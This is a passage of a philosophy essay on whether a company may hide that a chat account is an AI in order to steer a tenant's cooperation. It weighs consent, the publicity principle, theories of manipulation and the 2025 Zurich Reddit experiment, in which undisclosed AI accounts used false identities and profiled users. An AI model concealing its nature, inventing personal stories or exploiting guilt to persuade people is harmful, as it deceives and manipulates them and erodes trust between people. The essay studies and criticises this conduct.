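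Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, defines paternalism more broadly, as substituting your own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you regard yours as better. The aim need not be the other person's welfare. A company is paternalistic in this sense if it keeps the truth from Ines because it thinks she would foolishly grab the whole line if she knew. Ines still presses the button, but the company has settled in advance what she would be deciding about. The insult is the same if the company also profits. A company that has no opinion about her judgment and simply wants the capacity isn't paternalistic on either account. It is just using her, which the Kantian argument covers.

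Steering Ines can be defended as a way to protect whoever else shares her line, but in the worked case the company itself shares it. The company may ask her to hold back, or it may set and publish a limit on each account. Either would protect its share without requiring her to be wrong about who she is dealing with.

A defender of the company could appeal to "soft" paternalism, which allows interference when a choice isn't properly informed. Ines may refuse to cooperate with machines only because she wrongly believes that they never reciprocate. But the usual remedy for a lack of information is to provide it, whereas the company would be using one false belief to protect her from another. The company could answer that honest advice made no difference in 2019. If Ines understands the facts and still refuses, though, her choice is informed, and soft paternalism no longer gives the company a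 reason to interfere.

### May a listener assume that a speaker is human?

The strongest objection to this view is that people rarely know much about those they deal with, and nobody thinks this constantly wrongs them. If User 14 were a neighbour, Ines would not know how he voted, whether he was rich, or whether he held back out of kindness or calculation. He would have no duty to volunteer these facts, even though some might be deal-breakers for her. Why, then, should the company have to volunteer that User 14 is a machine?

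One answer is that some assumptions are so basic and widely shared that people may rely on them until told otherwise. Dougherty gives the example of sexually transmitted infections. Where everyone expects people to disclose an infection, a person who says nothing communicates that they have none. But he thinks a man who wants to sleep only with people born under Pisces probably ought to say so himself. Marchegiani argues that people can reasonably assume they are talking to a human, because until recently only humans could hold a sophisticated conversation. She adds that people can't be expected to run a Turing test every time they go online.

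It is unclear whether a wish to avoid machines is more like caring about infections or caring about star signs. The ten-point drop in cooperation in 2019 suggests that the wish is common enough for a company to anticipate. But the average could fall that much even if most players didn't mind at all, so the drop doesn't establish that machine identity is usually a deal-breaker. The stakes also differ between settings. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told el-Showk that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Ines would have that right under the broader version, but perhaps not under the narrower one, since the case assumes that she gains.

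Marchegiani's reason for expecting a person rests on what was true "until recently", so it weakens as people get used to AI systems that talk like humans. Ines might then have no firm belief about whether User 14 is human, in which case the company has no false belief to exploit. If she still assumed that every stranger was human, we might start to think her careless.

Dougherty denies that frequency alone can change what people are entitled to. If fraud becomes common, its victims may be less surprised, but they still don't consent to it. This seems right. Companies can't abolish Ines's entitlement by violating it often. But he also accepts that nobody is deceived by tall tales in a bar where everyone expects them, and that in business people may disguise the highest price they would pay. Both sides know about these practices and broadly accept them. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in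 *Not What I Agreed To*, offer a way to explain the difference. They argue that a deceived person may give valid consent, but not to what happened, and that the conventions of language help to settle what the person agreed to. If "user" in a tenants' app ordinarily means a tenant, then Ines has agreed to share with a tenant. That would no longer be true if everyone came to use the word for both people and programs.

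The entitlement therefore depends on the setting as well as the date. It is already weaker in a shop's help chat than in an app where neighbours share a line. Where it has weakened, a tenant who cares can reasonably be expected to ask, and the company must then answer truthfully. If she doesn't ask, her silence is better evidence that she doesn't mind. Lazenby and Gabriel, however, hold that by not asking we give up our claim only to facts whose importance the other side could not reasonably have anticipated. A company that leaves User 14 unlabelled because it expects tenants to mind cannot reasonably treat their silence as permission.

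## The view that people could agree in advance to unlabelled machines

Ines can't permit User 14's concealment on the evening itself, because the company would have to tell her what she was permitting. But she might have permitted it earlier. When she installed the app, it could have told her that some accounts belong to machines, that it doesn't mark them, and that tenants share their lines better as a result. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues sketch an argument for this kind of consent in advance, without endorsing it. It runs roughly as follows:

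1. Only the people who deal with machines may decide whether machines can hide what they are. If someone else decides for them, that violates their autonomy and dignity.
2. These people may know that labels reduce cooperation, and may value the lost cooperation enough to put up with deception.
3. They can't decide case by case. A machine that asks for permission to pass as human has already revealed itself, and nobody can un-know that.
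4. So if they can permit concealment at all, they must do it by agreeing beforehand on a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.
5. If they do agree, a machine that hides within the limits of the policy has their consent.

The researchers leave open whether such a policy would be ethical and whether people would accept it. Talal Rahwan told el-Showk that the group would rather not take a position on the moral question, although he thinks a blanket policy may not suit every objective.

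The third step is close to Korsgaard's point that nobody can assent to a deception while it is working. The argument avoids this problem because people agree to the policy in advance, not to each deception as it happens. Ines can know that the app leaves machines unmarked without knowing that User 14 is one, much as people know their friends might one day throw them a surprise party.

A tenant who keeps the policy in mind will no longer assume that User 14 is a neighbour. Suppose a fifth of the accounts are machines, and people cooperate ten points less with a known machine, as in 2019. With labels, that drop applies to a fifth of partners, so cooperation falls by two points on average. Without labels, a tenant who gives every partner a one-in-five chance of being a machine might cooperate two points less with all of them. The average loss is the same, but human neighbours now bear most of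 it. The policy increases cooperation overall only if people react less than proportionally to the possibility of a machine, or if they forget the policy. People can be bound by agreements they have forgotten, but a company that counts on tenants forgetting is again relying on their ignorance.

### The comparison with blind auditions

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose not to know whom they are dealing with. Major orchestras have musicians audition out of the jury's sight, mainly to prevent discrimination against women, and this also helps the orchestras hire good players whom a prejudiced jury would have rejected. Perhaps people would likewise agree not to be told whether they are dealing with a machine, if this helped them cooperate better with it.

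The researchers concede that hiding a machine's identity differs morally from holding a blind audition. Discrimination against groups of people is a serious problem, but nobody needs to be fairer to machines. A blind audition promotes both efficiency and fairness, whereas hiding a machine's identity may improve efficiency but compromise respect and dignity.

A difference that matters more for consent is that the jurors know about the screen. They don't know who is playing, but they have no false belief about it, and they find out when the orchestra hires the winner. The closest equivalent for Ines would be an app that hid what every partner was, with a notice saying so on the page where she makes her choice, so that she was uncertain instead of mistaken. Jurors can also agree that a player's gender doesn't affect the music, but a tenant may reasonably think that whether a partner is a machine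 affects how it will treat her, at least until someone shows her otherwise.

Two outside experts responded to the idea when the experiment came out. Virginia Dignum told Scientific American that people should have the option of finding out afterwards that they had dealt with a bot. But she added that if she rings customer service with a simple question, "I just want to get my answer." Her view is compatible with temporary concealment. Brent Mittelstadt preferred a default right to know in most situations, which would make concealment an exception that someone has to justify. He also told el-Showk that contact with another person can have psychological and social benefits that are hard to measure, and that developers who mainly pursue efficiency can easily ignore them. This is a problem for the second step of the argument, because people can't sensibly decide whether better cooperation is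 worth losing those benefits if nobody has measured them.

### Settings in which people already accept deception

Psychology experiments are an obvious precedent, and the 2019 experiment itself deceived about half of its players. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, quote the American Psychological Association's rules for such studies. The research must have significant value and no workable honest alternative. Researchers must not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can (debriefing) and let participants withdraw their data. Thomas Jefferson University's *Deception in Human Subjects* lists similar conditions under which US ethics boards may waive or alter informed consent, including that the risk is minimal and that participants are informed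 afterwards where appropriate.

The company could meet some of these conditions. The risk, a slow download, is small. It is less clear that the company lacks an honest alternative, because the 2019 researchers tried only one, a single sentence of advice. Debriefing is harder still. Researchers can reveal the deception once an experiment is over and they have their data, but Ines and User 14 go on sharing a line, so if the company tells her, she will know in all their later dealings. The company can't give her back her evenings, although it could pay her for them.

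Ordinary deception research is a poor example of consent in advance, because participants often agree to take part without being told that researchers may deceive them. Miller and colleagues object that this stops people from deciding whether they want to be in a deceptive study. They argue that debriefing may reduce the harm but doesn't cancel the wrong, just as paying damages for negligence doesn't cancel the violation of someone's rights.

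Poker is a better example in this respect, because all the players know that the others may bluff. They can leave between hands, they can lose only what they have staked, and the rules allow some deceptions, such as betting heavily on a weak hand, but not others, such as marking the cards. A player who wins because everyone else folded needn't show her hand afterwards, so consent in advance doesn't always depend on debriefing. But poker players can all bluff, and they are all on their guard. The company needs Ines to be off her guard, and she has no comparable secret to keep from User 14. Agreeing to one kind of deception also doesn't mean agreeing to others. Online poker sites generally ban bots, even though their customers have all accepted opponents who bluff.

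The most promising model is what Miller and colleagues call authorised deception. They proposed it for placebo experiments with the same four-group design as the 2019 study, in which some people get a drug, others get a placebo, and researchers mislead two of the groups about which they received. Researchers would use the consent form to tell participants that parts of the study have been deliberately misdescribed and will be explained at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has checked the form's account of the major risks and benefits.

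In *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, Martin and Katz tested whether such a warning would ruin an experiment. They recruited 40 adults, mostly students, and half of them read the warning. Everyone tried a "painkilling" cream that was really a moisturiser. While participants were getting used to the cream, the researchers secretly turned down a heat stimulus so that the cream seemed to work. They then applied the same heat with and without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the cream reduced pain by 1.05 points in the warned group and 1.40 in the other, which was not a significant difference. Nobody refused to take part after reading the warning, and nobody withdrew their data.

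This is encouraging, but the sample was small. The warned group still showed a clear placebo effect, though individual results varied so much that the warning could have weakened the effect considerably without a difference showing up in the comparison.

A company could copy much of the procedure. When Ines signed up, she would read that the app misdescribes some things about other users, that an outside body has checked that this doesn't leave tenants worse off, and that the company will explain once her lease ends. She could refuse and still have an internet connection. This would be much more respectful than saying nothing. But a vague warning works in a placebo study because so many things about the study could be false. The app tells tenants almost nothing about each other, so they would probably soon guess what the warning was about.

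The company might worry that the warning would put tenants off. Miller and colleagues answer the same worry about research volunteers. They argue that if people decline when they hear about the deception, this suggests they don't want to be deceived, which makes it harder to justify deceiving them without a warning.

### Could the company defend the policy openly?

A less demanding condition than consent is that whoever adopts a policy must be able to defend it in public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein take this "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls and apply it to governments that use nudges, ruling out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. Their practical reason is that a government that can't defend its policy faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out, but they give more weight to respect for the people it governs.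 *Publicity in morality* defends such a condition against Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who thought that the true principles of morality should perhaps stay secret if publishing them would make things worse overall.

Rawls traced the idea back to Kant, in whose version a principle of action is wrong if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this test applies to the general principle and not to each act that follows from it, so it may leave room for secrets. A police force can announce that it uses unmarked cars without saying where they are. Telling Ines about User 14 would defeat the company's purpose, but the company could similarly publish a rule that it leaves machines unmarked when both sides gain, without saying which accounts are machines.

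The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a similar test for lies. As Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, a lie is justified only if a reasonable public would accept the liar's defence of it. People planning a lie should try this defence on people unlike themselves, because liars convince themselves too easily. The company could do this without revealing anything to Ines by asking tenants in a building where it has no machines.

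Passing such a test may still not be enough. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that openly announces it will fight obesity by slipping subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes. The government has disclosed the type of influence, but viewers can't detect each instance. Bovens compares this to signing a blank cheque, because the government could also slip in advertisements for its own re-election. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at the front of the line is different, because a watchful customer can see what it is doing. Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person could in principle detect each instance, even if no sign points it out. This requirement protects the minority who never wanted the policy.

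A hidden machine is more like the subliminal pictures if nobody can spot it by paying attention, and most people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests failed to spot GPT-4.5. But the company could meet Bovens's condition by having User 14 answer truthfully whenever someone asks what it is, so that tenants who care can find out. This policy would let User 14 stay silent about being a machine until someone asked, but not actively impersonate a human.

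### Do nudges still work once people know about them?

Bovens thought that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, openness makes nudges less effective, as it does bots. Researchers have since tested this many times, mostly with defaults, where one option takes effect unless a person chooses another.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical end-of-life care form with answers already ticked in favour of either comfort or prolonging life. Among people who weren't warned about these defaults, 46.9% chose comfort over specific treatments when it was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of about 17 points. The gap was about 10 points among those who were warned. When the unwarned group then learned about the defaults and filled in a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained. Knowing about the defaults seems to have weakened their effect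 without eliminating it.

Most other studies have found that announcing a nudge weakens it even less. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this advantage disappeared in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two experiments took place in the field. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, describes one experiment in which announcing a default did weaken it, and the share of people giving part of a small bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. He also notes that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could answer simple questions about the announcement. Some announced nudges may have kept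 working because people missed the announcement.

These results help the company less than they seem to, because defaults and hidden identities work differently. Leaving a pre-ticked box alone is still the easiest thing to do after someone explains it. The effect of hiding User 14's identity depends on Ines's false belief, which an explanation removes.

The timing of the notice matters too. Nearly all the experiments tested notice in the moment, such as a message beside the choice itself. This is probably a harder test for a default than general notice that a government uses defaults somewhere, so a default that still works with notice in the moment should also work with general notice. For a hidden machine, notice in the moment is a label, and labels reduced cooperation in 2019. General notice leaves Ines unsure which accounts are machines, and we can't learn from experiments on nudges how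 she would respond to that uncertainty.

### Who has to agree?

The argument's first step is that the decision belongs to the people who deal with the machines, but many of them will never have made it. Ines may have moved in after the other tenants adopted the policy, or a guest may be using her account. A stranger who answers a telephone call from a machine hasn't signed anything. Even a tenant who ticked a box may not have read the terms. If half the people in an experiment can miss a notice placed in front of them, a clause in the terms of service is weak evidence of agreement.

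A defender of the policy could reply that reasonable people would have agreed to it if asked. This may help to show that the policy is good, but it doesn't show that Ines authorised it. Korsgaard's thief has still stolen, even if the owner was about to give him what he took. Hypothetical agreement also doesn't satisfy the argument's own first step, which requires the people concerned to actually choose. The publicity principle has the same limitation, since a company could be able to defend a policy to Ines without her having accepted it.

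Suppose instead that the tenants vote, and 80% are in favour of unlabelled machines. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that governments can nudge people without imposing an alien will on them if the nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. That is a reasonable defence of public policies that have to apply to everyone. Similarly, tenants can vote on a limit for each account because they share the lines. But if Ines has a personal claim to know what she is dealing with, as Lazenby and Gabriel's account suggests, her neighbours can't waive it for her, just as they can't consent to surgery on her behalf. She also can't help to vote out a company that sells internet access, as she could a government.

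The company could avoid relying on a majority by letting each tenant choose. Those who declined would see a label on every machine, and only those who accepted would meet unlabelled ones. Each tenant who accepted would have given real consent in advance, without spoiling the concealment for anyone who wanted it. The policy might not achieve much, though, because the tenants most willing to sign up are probably those who don't mind machines, and they might well cooperate with a labelled one anyway. It would be most useful to people who instinctively distrust machines, think this distrust is silly and want help overcoming it, but nobody knows how many of them there are.

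No published survey seems to have asked people whether they would accept a policy of hiding from them that they are dealing with a machine. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews in which most participants did not think deception was wrong in itself, but they reached no consensus on any of the proposed ways of using it in a trial. In the experiment by Martin and Katz, 19 of the 20 people who had read the warning were content to have had it, and 13 of those clearly preferred having it. Of the 20 who hadn't read it, 17 didn't wish they had. Most people in both groups approved of what had happened to them, so a company that asked its tenants afterwards whether they minded might learn very little about what they would have chosen beforehand.

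## The view that the method of persuasion matters, not the persuader's nature

The company might not need Ines's permission if User 14 only sent her messages that a neighbour could decently send. People often influence each other without asking first, and nobody needs consent to point out that a shared line works better when both sides hold back. On this view, whether User 14 acts wrongly depends on how it gets Ines to cooperate. Hiding that it is an AI would be wrong only if that turned an acceptable way of influencing her into manipulation.

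Whether it does depends on what manipulation is. It is easiest to see where the main theories disagree by applying them to the same few messages. Suppose User 14 is unlabelled and sends Ines one of these:

- a sound argument: "If we both hold back, we each get a decent line. If we both grab it, neither of us does."
- a true statement of its strategy: "I'll hold back tonight, and after that I'll do whatever you did the night before."
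- an appeal to guilt: "I held back last night and you took everything. You should be ashamed of yourself."
- an invented personal story: "I had a job interview by video last night and it froze three times. Please hold back tonight."

### Four theories of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. You manipulate someone if you deliberately affect her decision without her knowledge, or if you undermine the assumptions she normally relies on to notice such influence. In one example, you plan to spend an evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. The articles are true and you make a better decision, but Susser and colleagues think your friends have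 manipulated you, because you didn't know about their plan. On this theory, it isn't manipulation if your friends openly parade martinis in front of you or openly guilt-trip you, because you know what they are doing and can take it into account.

Another of their examples suggests that User 14's influence on Ines is hidden, even though she can see that it wants her to hold back. Smokers roughly understand that cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures because health officials want them to stop. Suppose the alcohol industry had secretly paid the officials to add the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink more instead. The same pictures would then be a hidden influence, because smokers would be wrong about who was behind them and why. Ines makes a similar mistake if she reads a company's message as a neighbour's request. On this theory, the sender's identity matters whenever it is part of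 the reason the message works.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting "psychological levers" that control someone's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Our strongest desire should be to do whatever we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make us notice what is important in it. People act manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from these settings. A man who sulks until he gets Chinese food, although it is his friend's turn to choose, is trying to make his preference count for more than it should. Someone who makes you sad by vividly describing starving children isn't manipulating you, provided he thinks their suffering deserves that much of your attention.

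Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own opinion of the ideal settings, just as a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. A racist who sincerely thinks people ought to be afraid doesn't manipulate them by stirring up their fear, though what he does may be even worse. Deliberately leaving out relevant information is manipulation, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on overheads. So whether the company manipulates Ines by leaving off the label depends on whether the company thinks a label is relevant to her choice. If it is convinced that distrust of machines is silly, it can leave the label off without manipulating her. That seems too lenient, because the company would avoid the charge of manipulation just by being sure that the label is irrelevant.

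The philosopher Anne Barnhill has a similar theory that avoids this result. In an example of hers that Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though he sincerely thinks his daughter should feel extremely guilty. According to her definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideal, in ways that are typically not in the person's interest or probably not in their interest on this occasion. Ines gains from holding back, but the definition includes the word "typically", and false beliefs about strangers and exaggerated guilt usually leave people worse off, so her gain on this occasion doesn't show that User 14 hasn't manipulated her.

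Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate each other even with good reasons and sound arguments. In one example, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and telling you true things you can easily check, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, even though you reasoned well and had good grounds for trusting him. Manipulators care about whether a reason works, so they will use a good reason when it works best. In a later definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". User 14 would fit the example if it kept its word for forty evenings so that Ines would suspect nothing when it took the whole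 line for a large backup on the forty-first.

On Klenk's theory, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she has for it. The manipulator need not be avoiding good reasons on purpose. Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* now prefers "indifference", because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan very thoroughly. To apply the theory to an app's notifications, we can ask whether the designers would have chosen the same notifications even if these hadn't shown users a reason to do anything. If so, the designers were indifferent to showing reasons, and the notifications are manipulative.

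### Where the theories disagree about User 14

The table applies each theory to the four messages, assuming throughout that User 14 is unlabelled and that Ines takes it for a neighbour.

| | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Failure to track reasons | Indifference to showing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound argument** | Not manipulative if it would convince her from any sender | Not manipulative, though leaving off the label may be | Manipulative only if the company deliberately ignores whether it is a good reason | Manipulative if the company would have sent anything that worked |
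| **True statement of strategy** | Manipulative if she relies on it because she thinks a neighbour wrote it | Manipulative only if the company thinks she needs to know that a machine wrote it | Manipulative if it prepares her for later exploitation | Manipulative if the company would have sent anything that worked |
| **Appeal to guilt** | Manipulative, because she is wrong about whom she let down | Manipulative, unless the company thinks she should feel that guilty | Usually manipulative | Usually manipulative |
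| **Invented story** | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Almost always manipulative |

The theories differ least over whether the story is manipulative. The interview never happened, so the story gives Ines no reason to hold back, and it strengthens her false belief that User 14 is a person. The only doubt arises under Klenk's theory, if a company invented the story because it thought this was the clearest way to show Ines how a clogged line affects people. The company would then care about showing her a reason, so it would be lying to her but perhaps not manipulating her.

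The theories disagree more about guilt. If a real neighbour sent the same message, Susser and colleagues would say that he was pressuring Ines openly and so not manipulating her. But when a hidden machine sends it, the influence is hidden because she notices the pressure without knowing that there is no neighbour for her to let down. On Noggle's theory, whether the message manipulates her depends on how much guilt the company thinks she should feel. The company may believe that she treated it unfairly by grabbing the line, but it can hardly believe that she should be ashamed of how she treated backup software.

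Suppose the company lets User 14 try a hundred messages and keep whichever one gets the most tenants to hold back, and the winner happens to be the sound argument. Ines receives a true and relevant reason that she can check for herself. On Klenk's theory the company has still manipulated her, because it would have sent her the story about the interview if that had worked better. On Noggle's theory the message itself isn't manipulative if the company believes it is true and relevant.

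It seems natural to say that the company has a bad policy but that Ines has little to complain about in this particular message. Klenk can largely accept this, since manipulation isn't wrong by definition on this theory. Much ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children count as manipulative, and Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible. So showing that concealment is manipulative in Klenk's sense isn't enough to show that it is wrong. We would also have to explain why this kind of indifference is objectionable.

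The theories also give different results when nobody at the company chose the message. Suppose the company tells User 14 only to get tenants to cooperate, and the system invents the job interview by itself. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls this unwitting manipulation, because a system that generates its own messages can manipulate people even if whoever uses it has no bad intentions. On Noggle's theory, someone must intend to lead Ines astray, and on Susser and colleagues' theory, someone must intend to hide the influence. Unless the system itself has intentions, neither condition is met. Klenk's theory handles the case better because the company was indifferent in the relevant sense, wanting a result and taking no care over how User 14 achieved it.

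Even if User 14 manipulates Ines, it may not be acting wrongly on balance. Most philosophers think that enough good can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be justified, although it would have been better to help her in some other way. The company can make the same kind of defence, but its case is much weaker because Ines gains only a somewhat better internet connection, and the company could have sent her the sound argument instead of the guilt trip.

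### Would the message survive disclosure?

This suggests testing a message by imagining that, just before Ines reads it, someone tells her that User 14 is an AI system run by the company. The message passes if it would still have influenced her about as much, and fails if it would have lost most of its effect, because the company was then relying on her mistake to persuade her. Unlike the publicity principle, this test applies to each message, so a company could defend its policy in public and still send some messages that fail.

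The invented story would fail, because a backup program doesn't go to job interviews. The guilt appeal would probably lose much of its force, though perhaps not all, because some people may feel bad about treating even a machine unfairly. The sound argument ought to pass, because the points total the same no matter who adds them up.

Two experiments from 2025 support this last prediction. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) recruited 955 people who each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief with little evidence behind it. Everyone then discussed the belief with a language model, which argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert, and varied whether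 the model wrote in a humanlike, conversational tone. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and neither what they were told nor the model's tone made a significant difference.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested short written messages instead of conversations. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

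Both experiments were large enough that a big penalty for AI authorship would probably have shown up. But a non-significant result is compatible with a small effect, and some people may have cared a lot about the label without this showing in the average. Both experiments also compared an AI with a human expert, whereas Ines thinks she is hearing from an ordinary neighbour.

Labels mattered little here but reduced cooperation in the 2019 game, probably because people were deciding different things. Someone who reads evidence against a conspiracy theory can judge it without knowing much about who wrote it. The 2019 players had no argument to judge. They had to predict what their partner would do next, and could reasonably think that this depended partly on whether the partner was human.

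The true statement of strategy is an intermediate case. Ines can work out for herself that holding back is the best reply to a partner who copies her, but she has to trust User 14 to keep its promise, at least until she has watched it for a few evenings. If she trusts it only because she thinks it is a neighbour, the promise fails the test on the first evening. It might pass by the twentieth, because she can then rely on User 14's record.

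### Problems with the test

A message can pass the test and still be manipulative. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her even though nothing about them is hidden. A guilt trip could work in the same way if User 14 had a label. The test would then show that the hidden identity made no difference, but not that the guilt trip was acceptable.

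Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on what the victim notices. Suppose Ines guesses that User 14 is a machine. If manipulation is hidden influence, the company hasn't manipulated her, although it did exactly what it did to the tenants who never guessed. That definition could also encourage governments to train people to spot manipulation when they should be stopping companies from attempting it. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The company would be using a manipulative practice whether or not Ines saw through it. For the same reason, it makes more sense to apply the disclosure test to what tenants would typically do than to what Ines happens to notice.

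The test can also be too strict. Suppose Ines would ignore the sound argument if she knew a machine had written it. The argument fails the test even though it is still sound, and the fault may lie in how she reacts to machines. A defender of the company will say that leaving off the label let her judge the argument on its merits. That defence is fair for an argument she can check, but it is much weaker for the promise, where she also has to judge the sender's reliability, and it does not justify the story at all.

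How much we disclose matters too. In Gorin's example of the planned lie, each piece of advice would still persuade you if you learned who gave it, but not if you learned why. Similarly, if User 14 is keeping its promises only to set Ines up, labelling it an "AI system" would not warn her of the danger. A stricter test would reveal the sender, its purpose and how it chose the message. Few messages from anyone would remain as persuasive under that test, since even a friend's advice can lose some of its appeal when we learn that the friend rehearsed it.

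Finally, someone could accept that a message was honest and relevant, and would have been equally persuasive with an AI label, but still object that nobody told her she was dealing with an AI. The Kantian objection to deception would explain her complaint if the company relied on her ignorance. But the disclosure test only concerns how she was persuaded, so we can't use it to determine whether she was entitled to the information for some other reason.

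### The Reddit experiment

These questions arose outside the laboratory in 2025. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. That April, the forum's moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts there for about four months, posting more than 1,700 comments.

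This forum may be the easiest place to defend unlabelled AI persuasion, because people who post there have asked strangers to try to persuade them and may well benefit from a good argument. The moderators still complained to the university, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong. Their reaction is hard to interpret at first, because the researchers had done at least four things that someone could object to.

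The researchers had hidden the fact that an AI was writing, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in an experiment. Some accounts had also used false biographies, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers had used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, in order to tailor the argument to that person.

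The moderators objected to all four. They pointed out that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI, and said its members come to talk to other people. They listed the false identities, described the profiling as an intrusion, and accused the researchers of experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using downloaded posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The Zurich researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule. They argued that they could test AI persuasion realistically only if people didn't know about it, and that the subject was important enough to justify this.

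Three of the four objections would still apply if human researchers had written every comment by hand. A researcher who falsely claimed to be a rape victim would be deceiving people about something that matters a great deal, and this would almost certainly count as manipulation under all four theories. Secretly profiling people would also remain objectionable. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's weaknesses. And the members still wouldn't have agreed to be research subjects. Because these objections have little to do with machines, they support the view that the method matters more than the persuader's nature.

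Profiling seems to have added little to the comments' persuasiveness. According to a draft of the researchers' results, comments that used a profile earned a delta about 18% of the time, compared with about 17% for comments that responded only to the post and about 3% for human commenters. If these figures are right, the objection to profiling has to be about privacy and respect rather than persuasive power. None of the AI comments were labeled, so we can't tell from the draft whether hiding the AI made any difference. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

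In the reverse case, an unlabelled AI would post only sound arguments, claim no biography and use no profiles. Under most theories of manipulation, there would be little wrong with its individual comments, provided whoever ran it cared about giving people good reasons. The moderators would still have objected, because it would have broken their rule against undisclosed AI. So their complaint about the AI itself doesn't depend on whether it used a bad method.

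A supporter of the view could reply that the forum's rule against undisclosed AI helps determine which methods are acceptable there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people. Members of r/changemyview had agreed to let other people argue with them, and the rule was one of their terms. The same bot could make the same sound argument in a forum that openly welcomed unlabelled bots without breaking any such term. But a supporter who replies this way concedes that a persuader's nature can matter, at least where people have made it a condition for listening. Ines's building has no such rule, so she would have to rely on what tenants can reasonably assume about the other users of their app.

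## The view that hidden machines harm trust between people

Some of the AI accounts on r/changemyview posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Readers may now be more likely to doubt a real survivor who posts there. Even if the people who talked with the AI accounts heard good arguments and changed their minds for the better, that doesn't help a survivor who took no part in those conversations.

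On this view, a hidden machine mainly harms people outside the interaction. Strangers can cooperate because each takes the other for a person and has a rough idea of how people behave. As with clean air, everyone relies on these assumptions and nobody owns them. A company that hides a machine makes them slightly less reliable for everyone. Suppose such a machine persuades Ines to cooperate, and both she and the company gain. Her upstairs neighbour, Tomas, gets nothing from their arrangement and may end up misjudging his neighbours.

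If that is right, Ines's permission isn't enough to justify hiding the machine, because she can waive only her own complaint. Good methods of persuasion aren't enough either, because a sound argument from a hidden machine leaves the other tenants just as unsure who is writing to them.

### Counterfeit people

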